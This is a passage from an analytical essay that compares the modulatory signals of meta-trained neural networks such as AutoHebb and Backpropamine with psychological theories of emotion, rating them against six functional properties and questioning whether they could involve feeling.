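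In appraisal theories, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed from the 1960s, an emotion requires an evaluation of what an event means for the individual. A cancelled train may anger someone travelling to a job interview and relieve someone who was dreading the trip. The evaluation may include whether the event helps or harms a goal, who caused it and whether anything can be done about it.

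AutoHebb's control network does something slightly similar, since its response to feedback also depends on the main network's activity. But the feedback is already an evaluation of the answer, set by the environment regardless of the network's needs. Food is less rewarding to an animal that has just eaten, but the simulated bees never get full, and they live for the same number of landings however little nectar they find.

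In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain continually regulates the body and interprets the resulting sensations using categories learned from experience. A racing heart can become part of fear before an operation or of excitement before a concert, so no single bodily or chemical state identifies an emotion. On this view, a modulatory signal of −0.7 would at most resemble one of the ingredients that the brain interprets, not an emotion itself. The networks also have no internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, to keep within limits. The simulated runner Half-Cheetah receives readings from its joints, but it can't become tired or hungry.

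*A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (LeDoux and Brown, 2017) sets the strictest requirements for emotion. It defines fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger and describes two sets of brain circuits that respond when someone sees a snake. A defensive circuit centred on the amygdala triggers bodily reactions and the release of neuromodulators that affect processing across much of the brain. A network of cortical areas, which also supports attention and working memory, combines the sight of the snake with knowledge about snakes, the effects of the defensive circuit and memories about oneself. In this theory, fear arises when the cortex forms a further representation of this combined state, including the fact that the danger is to oneself. LeDoux and Brown hold that every emotion requires the self to be involved.

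They support the separation with several findings. When a threatening image appears too briefly to be seen consciously, the amygdala and the body can respond even though people report no fear. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats but does not prevent people from feeling afraid. Neuromodulator release driven by the amygdala is therefore only one input to the feeling, and apparently not an essential one. A perfect artificial copy of that release would still be what LeDoux and Brown call a lower-order contribution.

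The commentary *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that their theory goes too far by restricting emotion largely to humans, although the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found very similar emotional circuits across mammals. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review of research on animals, reports a similar objection to higher-order theories of consciousness in general. A reviewer of LeDoux's later book *The Four Realms of Existence* asks why representing one's own mental states should create a new realm of consciousness, when it could be one more form of cognition.

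If the critics are right, an emotion may not need an abstract idea of oneself. But the commentary describes basic emotions as impulses to approach or avoid things in the world, which it says depend on an implicit sense of self. A change in the size of a weight update is not such an impulse, so the critics' view adds little support for comparing the networks' modulatory signal to emotion.

### Six properties

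These accounts suggest six properties to look for in a signal that resembles emotional modulation. The signal should arise within the system, respond to what matters to the system, affect several functions, outlast its immediate cause, and have a consistent positive or negative character. The system should also be able to represent the signal or the state it belongs to. The table gives rough ratings for an ordinary learning-rate schedule and five of the networks.

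| System | Arises within | Tracks what matters | Broad effect | Outlasts its cause | Consistent valence | Available to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Two-season network | Partly | Yes, food and poison | No | No | Yes | No |
| GasNet | Yes | Only indirectly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| *Backpropamine* | Yes | Yes, reward | No | No | No | Partly |
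| AutoHebb | Yes | Yes, correct answers | No | No | No | No |
| Liège network | Yes | Yes, past rewards | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The standard for the "what matters" entries is generous, because reward or feedback that the designer chose counts even though none of the networks has needs of its own.

Fear changes where an animal looks, how its heart beats, what it does next and what it remembers. AutoHebb's signal changes only plastic weights, and only after the network has produced its output. A defender of the comparison could reply that AutoHebb has no heart or attention to influence, and that in the basic version a single signal controls everything that can change within an episode. That is a fair answer to an objection about how many connections the signal reaches. The difference in the kinds of function affected remains, because the designers could have let the signal change how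 the main network's units respond, as the Liège signal does, but did not.

Research on artificial emotion has often given emotion a broad range of effects. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes emotion as a signal that can adjust attention, goal priority and search depth while a system runs. In NEMO, a planning system for robots that work with people, an "emotion selector" reorders subtasks according to the agent's emotional state. Such a system affects action much more directly than AutoHebb's signal does. But NEMO's designers labelled one of its variables an emotion and chose what it should do, whereas AutoHebb's signal acquired its function through meta-training, without any such label.

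Two recent papers on neuromodulation are more cautious about the biology or stay closer to learning. Li and colleagues propose "global transmitters" that would change how much each task counts towards a network's overall objective, and local transmitters that would control particular parts of the network. Razavi Rohani and colleagues add an adjustable offset to each unit's output and compare it to the slow background activity that reflects the state of the whole brain. They stress that the comparison is only "qualitative and illustrative".

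**Persistence.** Most of the signals last one step or one trial, so they are more like a short burst of dopamine than a mood. Gros describes moods as slow settings of the brain, such as being focused or easily distracted, within which faster processing takes place. AutoHebb's signal is too brief to be such a setting.

Emotions can also be brief. A fright may last only a few seconds and still leave a strong memory, and a short modulatory signal can leave a weight change that lasts for the rest of the episode. But all learning has lasting effects, so this similarity is not specific to emotion. A mood also affects how a person deals with unrelated events, and researchers could test for this in a network. They could give it a long run of errors on one set of items, then introduce new items and measure whether its signal was larger or smaller than usual. In the simplified ranking algorithm, the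 signal would be the same, because it depends only on whether the latest answer was wrong. A full AutoHebb network might show some carry-over, since earlier learning can change the activity that reaches the control network.

**Valence.** The sign of AutoHebb's signal, m, is arbitrary, as in *Backpropamine*, because flipping the signs of m and every plasticity coefficient together leaves the answers unchanged. A positive m therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas fear is unpleasant in everyone who has it.

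The best reply is to define valence by what the signal does, so that a signal is positive if it makes the network more likely to repeat its answer. Dopamine itself excites some cells and inhibits others, depending on their receptors, so we should not expect the sign of a chemical signal to mean anything by itself. The simplified ranking algorithm fits this definition of valence. In the earlier example, A's score was 4 below B's, and a signal of −1 moved it to 1.6 above, which reversed the answer. A signal of +1 would have moved it to 9.6 below and made the original answer more secure.

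The coefficients in a trained network have mixed signs, so researchers would have to test for valence by setting m to different values after many different answers. The ranking network might fail this test because part of its signal has the same sign after every answer. Even a signal that passed would have only a small part of valence as it exists in animals, which also seek out or avoid whole situations. The lack of valence matters less if the comparison is with arousal, which strengthens memories of both pleasant and unpleasant events.

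AutoHebb's main network never receives the modulatory signal m as an input. The signal affects it only through its plastic weights, which don't record m separately from the units' activity. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight change of 0.04 could come from a signal of 1 and activities whose product is 0.4, or from a signal of 0.5 and a product of 0.8. One weight is therefore not enough to distinguish a strong signal from high activity.

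The recurrent networks are somewhat different. In *Backpropamine*, the units that choose the actions also produce M(t), so their activity contains information about it. In a GasNet, a node can start emitting gas because the gas around it has reached a threshold. Neither case amounts to the self-representation that LeDoux and Brown require. A node that reacts to a gas level does not thereby represent itself as being in a state.

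### Function and feeling

The six properties concern function, and even a network with all of them might feel nothing. Arbib and Fellous (2004) discuss robot emotions in terms of function because "we have no criterion for saying that a robot has 'feelings'". Gros believes machines could have "true internal emotions", in the sense of mechanisms roughly analogous to those in animals, but he doesn't expect their experience to match that of humans or animals in the foreseeable future.

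If the functional effects of an emotion can occur in a human without a reported feeling, as in the experiments with unseen threats, finding similar effects in a network is weak evidence that it feels anything. Some researchers would dispute the human case because they think a person can have a feeling without being able to report it. Panksepp, for example, thought that basic feelings arise in old circuits below the cortex, and Antonio Damasio thinks they arise when the brain represents the state of the body.

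Panksepp's and Damasio's views give little reason to think that a modulatory signal involves feeling. Panksepp's evidence comes from circuits that mammals inherited from common ancestors, and in Damasio's theory feeling requires a body whose condition the brain can sense. A network that multiplies its weight changes by a number it has computed has neither those circuits nor such a body.
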